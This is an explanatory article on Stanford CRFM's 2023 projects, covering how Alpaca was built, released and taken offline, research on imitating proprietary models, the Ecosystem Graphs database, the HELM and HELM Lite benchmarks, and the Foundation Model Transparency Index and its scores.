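# Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models in 2023: Alpaca, Ecosystem Graphs, HELM and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

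## The center and Alpaca: how the model was made, released and taken offline

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) is part of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The computer scientist Percy Liang directs it, and its members come from more than ten departments, according to the center. Rishi Bommasani, who helped build and organize the center as a doctoral student, works on society and policy.

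A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A newly trained language model only continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions and good answers, so that it follows requests.

In early 2023, academics had difficulty studying instruction-following models. OpenAI sold access to one, text-davinci-003, but did not release its weights. Meta had just shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, but had not instruction-tuned them. On March 13, 2023, five Stanford doctoral students and three faculty members posted an announcement, *Alpaca*, in which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote that no easily accessible model came close to text-davinci-003. They had found a way to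 make a similar model for under $600.

### How the model was made

Alpaca is LLaMA 7B, the smallest of Meta's four LLaMA models at seven billion weights, after one round of instruction tuning. The data is usually the expensive part of such tuning, since people have to write thousands of varied tasks and good answers to them. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had already avoided most of that work in *Self-Instruct*. They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one worked example, and had a language model extend the list. At each step, their program showed the model eight instructions from the pool and collected the new ones it generated. The model then produced inputs and answers for these, and the program threw out any instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one. With OpenAI's plain GPT-3 as the generator, this gave about 52,000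 instructions. One author checked 200 examples and judged only 58% of the outputs correct and acceptable.

The Stanford team kept the 175 seed tasks but changed how they generated new data from them, which made the data cheaper to produce. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, they replaced plain GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, asked for twenty tasks per request, and generated one example per task instead of two or three. They also dropped the separate procedure for classification tasks.

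The software developer Simon Willison reprinted the prompt in full on the day of the release (Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*). The prompt begins with rules that instructions should be in English, one or two sentences long, and varied in their verbs, and that answers should stay under 100 words. The rules also exclude tasks that a text model cannot do, such as setting a reminder. Three randomly chosen seed tasks follow as examples, including explaining an idiom and writing a haiku, and the model continues the list from a blank number 4. Repeating this many times produced 52,000 unique instructions with answers, for less than $500 in OpenAI fees. About 40% of the instructions came with extra text to work on, such as an article to summarize.

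The team tuned LLaMA with ordinary supervised training. A program gave LLaMA instructions, compared its word-by-word predictions with text-davinci-003's answers, and adjusted the weights slightly to make those answers more likely. The team went through the data three times in batches of 128 examples, making roughly 1,200 adjustments. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100 at most cloud providers' prices. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, which drew on human ratings of its answers, but the Alpaca team skipped that stage.

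The $600 covered only the last step in making Alpaca, after others had paid for two much larger ones. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, report that training LLaMA 7B took 82,432 hours of A100 time. Tuning Alpaca took 24 A100 hours, so the base model needed about 3,400 times as much. The $100 spent on tuning implies an hourly price of a little over $4 at most, and at that price LLaMA 7B alone would have cost up to about $340,000. Meta's researchers estimated that developing the whole LLaMA family had occupied 2,048 of these chips for around five months. The $600 also excludes the cost of training text-davinci-003, since $500 of it paid only for that model's answers. Salaries are excluded too, though the work took less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

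### How good it was

The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. They used instructions from the Self-Instruct evaluation set, which covers everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

Alpaca won 90 of 179 comparisons with text-davinci-003, or 50.3%. The standard error of that share is the square root of 0.503 × 0.497 / 179, or about 0.037, which gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 58%. The data are therefore consistent with Alpaca losing by 57 to 43 or winning by the same margin. They do rule out a much heavier loss, and the team was presumably surprised that such a small model did this well.

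The interval only covers chance in the choice of prompts. It does not cover the choice of judges, who had built one of the two models and, coming from a single lab, may have shared tastes that blinding would not remove. The prompts came from the same researchers who had written the seed tasks. The evaluation set has 252 instructions, but the announcement does not account for 73 of them, which may have been ties. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity, and said they would start a more rigorous evaluation with HELM, CRFM's testing framework.

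*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), written by much of the same team, reported a better test two months later. Sixteen paid crowdworkers compared models on 805 instructions from five public sets. They preferred Alpaca's answer to text-davinci-003's 40.7% of the time, give or take 1.7 points, which is a clear loss and just below the interval from the students' own test. Instruction tuning still helped a great deal, since untuned LLaMA 7B won only 6.5% of its comparisons. Oddly, a version tuned on only 10,000 of the examples scored 44.3%, so the crowdworkers' preferences showed no benefit from the other 42,000.

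Like other language models, Alpaca often produced fluent false statements, called hallucinations. Taori and colleagues reported on launch day that it seemed to do this even more than text-davinci-003. When they asked it for the capital of Tanzania, for example, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma had replaced as the capital in 1974.

### The reasons for releasing it

On March 13 the team published the 52,000 examples, the code that generated them and the training recipe. They also opened a public web demo. They held back the weights and asked Meta for guidance, since Alpaca's weights are a modified copy of Meta's.

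The team first discussed the risk that publishing the recipe would show people who want to do harm that they could turn LLaMA into a usable assistant for a few hundred dollars. They thought this risk worth accepting because the same knowledge might prompt others to work on defenses, and because academics would get a model they could study in controlled experiments. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add very little further risk.

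That is hard to dispute for the data and code, since anyone with $500 and some programming skill could have regenerated them. The team also made the broader judgment that the benefits to research outweigh the danger of the recipe, but offered no measurement to support it. The recipe was useful only to people who had LLaMA. Meta was granting access case by case, but LLaMA weights had already leaked by the time The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* covered the release, so Meta's approval process was no longer much of a barrier.

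The team treated the demo as a separate risk because it let people use a working model that they could not have trained themselves. They filtered its outputs through OpenAI's content moderation service, which blocks material that OpenAI's usage policies define as harmful. They also watermarked the text with a method by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which makes the model slightly favor a hidden, shifting subset of words when generating text. A detector that can reconstruct the subset checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. The team said that this could identify Alpaca's outputs only with some probability. They also acknowledged that users could bypass both measures if the weights were released, or by training their own model.

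The Alpaca team barred commercial use and gave three reasons. Meta had licensed LLaMA only for non-commercial use, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures for general use. Only the third reason concerns Alpaca's behavior.

### The withdrawal

The demo lasted about a week. The Stanford Daily reported that the researchers shut it down on March 21, less than a week after the release, which does not fit a March 13 launch. The technology news site The Register seems to have reported the story slightly earlier. Solomon's *Elon Musk's Vision for AI Has Been Turned on Its Head*, a newspaper column from the same week, mentions a Register report from "late Monday night", which would be March 20. Time zones could explain the difference.

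In a short statement, Stanford said that the demo had mostly done its job of making the research accessible, and that the team was taking it down "given the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". News headlines emphasized hallucinations. The Register's was *Stanford sends 'hallucinating' Alpaca AI model out to pasture*, which the forum user tangor (2023) reposted on March 22. Gizmodo's was *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*, but the article itself quotes the official statement and says there was no word on exactly what had gone wrong.

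Hallucination is a poor explanation for the shutdown, because the team had already described the problem, with an example, on the day the demo opened a week earlier. A content filter of this kind also screens for harmful material, not factual errors such as a wrong capital city. The statement suggests that the filter missed harmful outputs, though it gives no examples. Jeffrey, in *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns*, took the remark about filters to mean that internet users had ruined the model. Nothing in the published recipe would let visitors change the model, since Alpaca's weights came from a fixed set of examples.

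Only the demo went offline. The researchers told AI Business' *That Was Fast* that the dataset and training code were still available for download, and that they were waiting for Meta's guidance on the weights. To avoid distributing Meta's model, they later published only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which is hosted on Hugging Face's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page. Anyone who already has LLaMA can use this file to recover Alpaca exactly, but the file is useless without LLaMA. The license allows only non-commercial use.

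By then the demo mattered less than it had in mid-March. Within weeks Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, published Alpaca-LoRA, a spinoff that could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi computer. Its live demo was open to the public at the start of April, after Stanford had closed its own. More than 2,400 users had copied the original code to make their own versions. The team had predicted this when they conceded that others could get around their safeguards, and it happened before they had released any weights. According to Ecosyste.ms, the project's code was still public in May 2026, with about 30,000 stars (bookmarks from users) and no changes since July 2024.

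Dubois and colleagues used logs from the closed demo to check whether their public test questions resembled what people ask. They selected by hand 200 real instructions that contained nothing personal or unsafe. Models' scores on the two sets matched closely. The demo's terms of use did not allow the team to publish the logs.

### Copying a stronger model

Willison was delighted with Alpaca, mainly because of its size. He thought LLaMA's biggest weakness had been its lack of instruction tuning, and that $100 of computing had now fixed this in a model small enough for a phone. He also cautioned, as many enthusiasts did not, that the Stanford comparison had probably used the full 13-gigabyte model, and that he had seen no solid comparison with the compressed 4-gigabyte version hobbyists were running.

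On March 14, The Decoder reported, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a company selling wide access to its model lets competitors nearly clone it without building their own fine-tuning dataset. He said lawsuits might not help, because no court had yet tested a ban on commercializing such imitations, and even if a ban held, the copies would circulate on BitTorrent. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty members behind Alpaca, told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA and that the base model remained the bottleneck.

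Researchers at Berkeley tested the question that May. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, a much larger and more varied collection than Alpaca's. At first the results looked wonderful. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Then the researchers gave the models benchmarks with checkable answers in general knowledge, coding and factual recall, and the tuned models did no better than the untuned ones on any of them. Sometimes they did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, the percentages of correct answers were these:

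| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-written questions and answers of the same kind | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned one 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One tuned model answered a technical question about machine learning with a well-organized overview, list of differences and summary whose content was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise in a subject tend to miss such errors, which is a reason to be careful with every preference score for Alpaca, including the 40.7%.

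Gudibande and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a model acquires its knowledge during the first, enormous round of training, and that a tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller mostly changes how the model presents that knowledge. This agrees with Hashimoto's view and with the finding that 10,000 examples served Alpaca about as well as 52,000. It narrows Yudkowsky's claim but does not refute it, because the same researchers concluded that a group with an equally strong base model can easily copy a rival's persona and behavior, and so skip the expensive tuning data.

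The bottom row of the table shows that narrow copying worked, a result the paper's title understates. With data aimed at one kind of question, the 13-billion-weight model closed about two-thirds of its gap to ChatGPT. The researchers had tried only simple ways of collecting data and only supervised training, and they noted that more advanced methods might do better.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. The practice is generally called distillation: a stronger "teacher" model produces answers, and a developer trains a "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents. The review found that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run. This is reporting and not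 a controlled experiment, but it describes specific cases. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 bilingual examples from them to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. They used a fifth as much data as Alpaca on a base model ten times the size, which is broadly in line with the Berkeley results.

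In September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The distillation had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

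## Ecosystem Graphs and HELM: recording how models connect and testing them

Alpaca was built on work by Meta, OpenAI and the University of Washington, and many commercial AI products have similar dependencies that their users cannot see. Two weeks after the Alpaca announcement, CRFM released Ecosystem Graphs, a public database for recording these dependencies. In the launch post *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Liao and Liang argued that transparency was declining just as companies were putting foundation models into products like Microsoft Word. They quoted OpenAI's new report on GPT-4, in which the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method.

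### Assets and dependencies

The database holds three types of asset: datasets, models and applications. An asset's dependencies are the other assets needed to build it. For example, Stability AI's image editor Stable Diffusion Reimagine depends on the model Stable Diffusion, which depends on LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. The assets and dependencies form a directed graph, in which each asset is a labeled point and each dependency is an arrow. These dependencies also link organizations. Microsoft relies on OpenAI, for instance, because its Bing search uses GPT-4.

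Each asset has an "ecosystem card" of metadata. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the project's paper, sorts the fields into three groups. Basic fields include the name, organization and date. Construction fields cover how the makers built the asset, including the carbon emissions from training a model. Downstream fields cover the license, the permitted uses, and whether users can report problems. The people filling in a card write "None" if they looked for something, such as a feedback form, and did not find it. They write "Unknown" if the fact must exist but nobody has published it, as with a model's training emissions, which have a figure even if it is zero. Counting the two labels separately lets readers distinguish secrecy from missing safeguards.

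Alpaca and its demo, drawn in this form, come to six assets:

| Asset | Type | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct seed tasks | Dataset | Nothing (people wrote all 175) |
| text-davinci-003 | Model | Training data that OpenAI has not disclosed |
| Alpaca's 52,000 examples | Dataset | Seed tasks, text-davinci-003 |
| LLaMA | Model | Collections of public text |
| Alpaca | Model | LLaMA, the 52,000 examples |
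| Alpaca web demo | Application | Alpaca, OpenAI's content moderation service |

LLaMA 7B has no separate row because the database normally gives a family of models a single entry. Two of the team's three reasons for barring commercial use, Meta's license and OpenAI's terms, came from these dependencies. Closing the demo did not affect Alpaca-LoRA because, as the table shows, it depended only on LLaMA and the published examples.

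The original *Ecosystem Graphs* paper (2023) reported 262 assets from 63 organizations at launch: 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications, with 356 dependencies between them.

### Hubs, and what a regulator could do with them

A hub is an asset with unusually many connections. Bommasani and colleagues identified four hubs at launch. Two were datasets: The Pile, which developers including Meta and Yandex had used for training, and P3, a collection for instruction tuning. The third was PaLM, a large language model on which Google had built specialized models for vision, robotics, mathematical reasoning and medicine. The fourth was the ChatGPT API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's model.

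PaLM and ChatGPT were both hubs, but most of the models built on PaLM were Google's own. Google could therefore in principle trace and repair a flaw by itself, although it had just announced that it would open PaLM to outside developers. Many companies in many industries built products on ChatGPT. None of them could inspect the model, and a fault or outage at OpenAI could affect them all at once.

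An auditor with limited time could therefore start with the hubs, then check assets with known failures or many "Unknown" fields. An investigator could also follow the arrows from a faulty asset to the assets that depend on it. In 2023, for example, the researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material. The graph can list the recorded models trained on LAION-5B and the products built on those models.

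Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with the car industry, where the US road safety regulator can trace faults in different makes of car to a shared part and order a recall. The regulator has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. AI had no such body when they wrote, and they were not confident that anyone would tell developers further down the chain about a faulty dataset, let alone withdraw the affected products.

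The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was the first regulator to rely on the Ecosystem Graphs database. It began studying the market for foundation models in May 2023 and at first proposed to build its own database, but then worked with the Stanford team for several months and used theirs instead. In its September 2023 report, the CMA found that 42% of the tracked models had open weights and that the most common license was Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

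The 42% open share in the database may not hold for the market. Companies can keep closed models private, so a count based on public announcements probably overstates the open share. The count also gives a little-used academic model the same weight as GPT-4. A competition regulator would presumably care more about how many people and businesses use each model, which the database does not measure.

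### The limits of a hand-made record

People find and enter the assets by hand. The team checked new research papers every day and watched developers' blogs, social media accounts and press coverage. They could not include everything, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted more than 150,000 models. They chose assets that were prominent, had an outsized impact or represented a wider class, such as music models. They admit that prominence is subjective. Representatives of the South Korean government contacted the team to help add Korean models that the English-language media had missed. Anyone can propose an entry through an online form, but a maintainer has to check it against a public source.

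More effort would not reveal links that companies keep secret, which the team call "dark matter". OpenAI disclosed nothing about the datasets behind GPT-4, and many companies advertise a product as using "generative AI", or OpenAI's technology, without naming the model. This especially weakens the analysis of hubs, which are identified by their recorded connections, because a supplier looks less important than it is when its customers don't name it.

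The 2024 paper, which the team presented at the AI ethics conference AIES that October, gives new totals:

| | March 2023 | 2024 paper | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 64 | 112 | 75% |
| Models | 128 | 359 | 180% |
| Applications | 70 | 97 | 39% |
| All assets | 262 | 568 | 117% |

The database's list of applications grew least, even though companies were rushing to put ChatGPT and its rivals into products at the time. This is most likely because the database relied on a daily check of new papers. Researchers write papers about models and datasets, but few companies write one about a product. The database therefore had its weakest coverage of applications, through which foundation models reach the public.

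Keeping the database current was already difficult. Developers released more than 50 assets in one week of May 2024, and at that rate it would take them less than three months to release as many as the whole database held. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that their own contributions would increasingly fall short. They proposed that each major developer appoint someone to maintain its entries, much as listed companies report their earnings every quarter.

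They also described the database as "updated weekly", but that seems to have ended soon afterwards. The data are in files in a public code repository. A copy of Stanford CRFM's project list dates the repository's last update to January 24, 2025, and a copy from March 2026 shows no later date. Stanford CRFM's website still had Ecosystem Graphs in its menu in May 2026. The AI Index, Stanford's annual report on the field, took all its 2024 figures on foundation models from the database, including the numbers by country and release strategy. For the comparable figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the editors used a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI.

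### HELM and its additions in 2023

Ecosystem Graphs contains almost nothing about how well a model works. CRFM measured that in a separate project, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), released in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. At the time, each developer chose which tests to report, so results were hard to compare. HELM tested 30 models on the same scenarios with the same prompts. A scenario is one task with its test questions, such as answering questions about a passage or summarizing a news story.

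They took seven kinds of measurement where they could:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model that is 70% confident is right about 70% of the time
- robustness, or whether the answer survives small changes such as typing errors
- fairness, or whether it survives a change of dialect or of the people mentioned
- bias in how the model's text represents social groups
- toxicity
- efficiency

HELM is also software, and its maintainers kept extending it. According to a copy of the release log on Ecosyste.ms, the first results in 2023 were for commercial models from Cohere, Aleph Alpha, AI21 and Writer. Results for Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 followed, along with two open families, Pythia and RedPajama. The next version added results for Alpaca, MPT, Falcon and Vicuna, a chatbot that another group had made from LLaMA. The Alpaca team had promised this more rigorous evaluation in March, and it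 arrived months after the demo had closed.

The log also records a mistake in how the software handled test questions with several correct answers. When it used such a question as an example in a prompt, it joined all the correct answers into one. The maintainers fixed this and corrected the published results of AI21's and Writer's models on four scenarios. Outsiders can find errors like this because CRFM publishes every prompt and the model's answer to it.

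In November 2023 CRFM applied the same approach to models that make images from text. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), by Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, tested 26 models on 62 scenarios. Earlier evaluations had mostly measured whether an image matched its description and looked good. HEIM covers twelve aspects, including originality, reasoning, knowledge, bias and the ability to follow prompts in other languages. Crowdworkers rated images for some aspects, and software scored the rest.

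No model was best at everything. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did well across the human ratings, but other models beat it on particular aspects, and most models were poor at reasoning and at languages other than English. The automatic scores often agreed only weakly with the human ratings, especially on how realistic or attractive an image was. This makes it harder to test image models cheaply, because human ratings are expensive.

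### HELM Lite

By late 2023 the original benchmark had become a burden. Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, called it elegant and comprehensive but "quite heavyweight", renamed it HELM Classic and introduced a smaller successor on December 19. They cut several things:

- **Repeated runs.** HELM shows a model a few solved examples before each question. HELM Classic tried three random choices of examples, and HELM Lite tries one. Individual scores become noisier, though the team hoped that the overall results would stay stable.
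- **Altered questions.** HELM Classic reworded its questions to measure robustness and fairness. Those scores had mostly risen and fallen with accuracy, so they added little.
- **Calibration.** To measure it, a tester needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, and many newer commercial models no longer reveal them.
- **Document search.** One scenario that tested it was very expensive to run.

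The team made the other cuts to save money, but it dropped calibration because companies had stopped providing the information needed to measure it. Outsiders could no longer check whether a model's confidence deserved trust. HELM Lite measures only capabilities, and the team left safety to a separate benchmark it was developing with MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium.

The savings made room for tests of medicine (questions from US medical licensing exams), law (tasks in legal interpretation) and translation into English from five languages. The benchmark also covers school and competition mathematics, exam questions on technical subjects, elementary science, and questions about stories and Wikipedia articles. Some of the new tests are narrow. The legal one uses 5 of the 162 tasks in its source, LegalBench, so a high score on it is weak evidence of general legal ability.

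### Mean win rate

HELM Lite's scenarios use different kinds of score. Some count exact matches, while others give partial credit for overlapping words. Liang and colleagues thought it dubious to average such different quantities, so they ranked models by mean win rate instead. In each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate is the average over all scenarios. With *M* models and *S* scenarios, the formula for model *i* is:

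mean win rate of *i* = (1/*S*) × the sum over scenarios of (number of models that *i* beats) / (*M* − 1)

A win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by forty points. The team pointed out that the result also depends on which other models are in the comparison. An invented example with five scenarios shows how much this can matter. It starts with models A and B, and a weaker model, C, is added later.

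| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Scenario 2 | 75 | 72 | 60 |
| Scenario 3 | 66 | 60 | 40 |
| Scenario 4 | 58 | 62 | 60 |
| Scenario 5 | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Average score | 65.8 | 63.6 | 52.4 |
| Mean win rate without C | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Mean win rate with C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Before C is added, A leads by winning three of the five scenarios. C comes last in those three and between A and B in the other two, where B now beats two models and A beats none. B's mean win rate is therefore (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.7, and B takes the lead although neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

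### What HELM Lite found

The team tested 31 models from eleven developers. GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate. The newer GPT-4 Turbo ranked lower, which Liang and colleagues attribute to it following instructions less well. HELM's software marks most answers automatically, so a correct answer in the wrong format can lose points.

This problem affected some models more than others. For open models such as Llama 2, the team tested the base version, which continues a pattern of examples. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude only as assistants, which tend to add explanations. For tasks that required a written answer, the team gave GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 extra instructions, ending with a request to follow the format, but this only partly worked. The team defends being strict about format because another program, unlike a human reader, may not be able to use a badly formatted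 answer. That seems fair for a developer building software on a model. But the overall ranking could mislead someone who wants to know which model has more medical knowledge, since GPT-4 Turbo did best on the medical questions.

The top model varied a good deal by scenario. GPT-4 led on law. Yi 34B, a much smaller open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, did best on questions about books and film scripts. Llama 2 70B came first at answering Wikipedia questions from memory, and the smaller of two PaLM 2 versions came first when models were given the relevant passage. Some scores were lower than those the developers had published. The team could not say exactly why, because developers often keep their prompts private. Some developers also use elaborate methods to raise their scores, such as sampling many answers and taking the most common one.

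### What testing costs

The first round of HELM cost about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and used 19,500 hours of computing on graphics chips for open ones, according to its 2022 paper. Each new model added to the expense. For HELM Lite, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and AI21 gave the team free credits to run their models, and the cloud company Together did the same for the open ones. Relying on gifts from the companies it tests is awkward for an independent tester, though the published prompts and answers make favoritism easier to detect.

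Researchers at IBM studied how much of this expense was necessary. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, from August 2023, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues removed parts of HELM's existing results and checked whether the ranking of models changed. A small fraction of the test questions was usually enough to reproduce the ranking. They also designed a procedure that gives every model a short test, then tests more thoroughly only those that seem to belong near the top, where small differences matter most. This often cut the computing by a factor of 100 or more, with little loss of reliability.

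The same study found that removing a low-ranked model could change which model led HELM, so the reversal in the invented example can happen in practice. A few questions may be enough to rank models, but they give only a rough estimate of how often any one model is wrong. Somebody deciding whether to use a model for medical questions needs its error rate more than its rank.

HELM's maintainers added a tutorial on the IBM method in the same software version that introduced HELM Lite. HELM Lite still used up to 1,000 questions per scenario and saved money mainly through the cuts described above.

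### Maintenance mode

CRFM kept developing HELM after 2023. The log on Ecosyste.ms lists new leaderboards for exam questions and instruction following, and tests for models that interpret images. Active development ended on June 1, 2026, when HELM entered maintenance mode.

Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software when they have time. The code and existing leaderboards stay online, but the maintainers will not add new features to the software or new results to the leaderboards, and they can no longer actively support research collaborations. They still accept fixes for serious bugs and code that lets HELM run well-known new models and scenarios, so somebody can still test a 2027 model at their own expense.

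Even the old tests may gradually stop working. Many of them send requests to companies' servers, and a company can change its interface or retire a model at any time. The volunteers expect this to break some scenarios and models, and they advise users to check that a test still runs properly before relying on it. Once a company retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat the test and can check the score only against the answers that CRFM saved.

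## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring, results and responses

Companies' secrecy left many gaps in Ecosystem Graphs and later forced cuts to HELM. On October 18, 2023, CRFM and colleagues at MIT and Princeton published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an attempt to measure that secrecy. Some of the same researchers had scored developers against the draft EU AI Act in June, but the Index was much broader. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani said he hoped the comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more.

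### The questions and the rules

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) divides transparency into 100 indicators. Each is a yes-or-no question about whether a developer discloses a given fact, such as the size of its model, and is worth one point. The 32 upstream indicators cover what goes into building a model, including data, human labor and computing. Another 33 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks. The 35 downstream indicators cover the model's distribution, usage rules and effects on society.

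The team chose ten influential and varied companies and judged each on one flagship model. This kept the work manageable, but a company may be more open about its other models. OpenAI, for example, withheld most details of GPT-4 but had released the weights of its speech model Whisper. The team picked BLOOMZ for Hugging Face, which had led BigScience, the large research collaboration that produced the model.

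The index counted only information that the developers themselves had made public by September 15, 2023, either in their documentation or through a link from it. Points rewarded disclosure, not good conduct, so a company that disclosed paying data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 but did not disclose it would not. A developer could usually earn a point by stating that it did not do the thing in question. The team scored generously and usually rounded up when an answer seemed worth half a point.

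### One indicator from start to finish

One of the model indicators, "external model access protocol", covers how outsiders get access to the model. To earn the point, a developer must disclose where to apply, the criteria for choosing applicants, and a reasonable period within which it will decide.

Two researchers independently scored every developer on every indicator, recording for each a 0 or a 1, the web pages used and a written justification. GPT-4 earned the point for researcher access because OpenAI had a program with an application form, published criteria and an expected wait of four to six weeks, which met all three requirements. Several other closed developers had application forms but often did not explain how they would assess applications. The paper's text names four developers that earned this point, while its table of scores also includes Cohere. The table must be right,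 because the total for that group of indicators adds up only if Cohere's point is counted.

The two researchers agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since most answers were "no". A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The team reported a kappa of 0.67, which by convention counts as "substantial" agreement. It implies chance agreement of about 55%: (0.852 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.67. The researchers had disagreed on the other 148 scores, usually because one of them had missed a document or read the definition differently, and they settled these by discussion. There were about 15 disputed scores per company, so a lead of a point or two in the final ranking means little.

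The team then sent each company its scores and justifications and gave it two business weeks to object. All ten replied. Eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that AI21 Labs and Google contested nothing. The team had promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rejected objections had merit.

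### Results

The average score was 37 out of 100. The last column below comes from a separate chart in the paper.

| Developer and model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total | Average of 13 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 (open) | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 | 57% |
| Hugging Face, BLOOMZ (open) | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 | 52% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 | 47% |
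| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 (open) | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 | 47% |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 | 41% |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 | 39% |
| Cohere, Command | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 | 31% |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 | 20% |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 20% |
| Amazon, Titan Text | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 13% |

Meta scores 54 in total but 57% in the chart because the two figures are weighted differently. The total weights every indicator equally, while the chart groups 76 of the indicators into 13 "major dimensions", such as data or risks, and weights each dimension equally. This helps Meta, which earned all three points for model access but four of the ten for data, because the two dimensions count equally in the chart. The order of the companies is the same under both methods, apart from two ties.

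Developers disclosed least about data, labor and computing, where they earned 20%, 17% and 17% of the available points. They disclosed much more about what their models could do (62%) than about the risks (24%) or their steps to reduce those risks (26%). Eight of the ten did not disclose their model's size.

Downstream impact had the lowest average score, 11%. No developer published how many people its model affected, which industries or countries they were in, or how someone harmed by the model could seek redress. The three open developers got a point for disclosing how many applications used their models, because Hugging Face's website lists public demos built on them. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that this was a poor substitute for a real count.

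Of the 100 indicators, 82 were met by at least one developer. The team concluded that companies could disclose much more by copying their competitors, probably without serious damage to their business. This is convincing for the 71 indicators that several developers met, but less so for the 11 that only one developer met. Six of those 11 were met only by BLOOMZ, including the indicators on the sources of its data and the employers of its data workers. BLOOMZ came from a research collaboration, which has less to lose from such disclosures than a company selling access to its model.

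### Open and closed developers

The three open developers averaged 51 points and the seven closed ones 31. Most of the difference came from the upstream indicators, where open developers earned 53% of the points and closed developers 9%. On the model indicators, open developers earned 51% and closed developers 39%.

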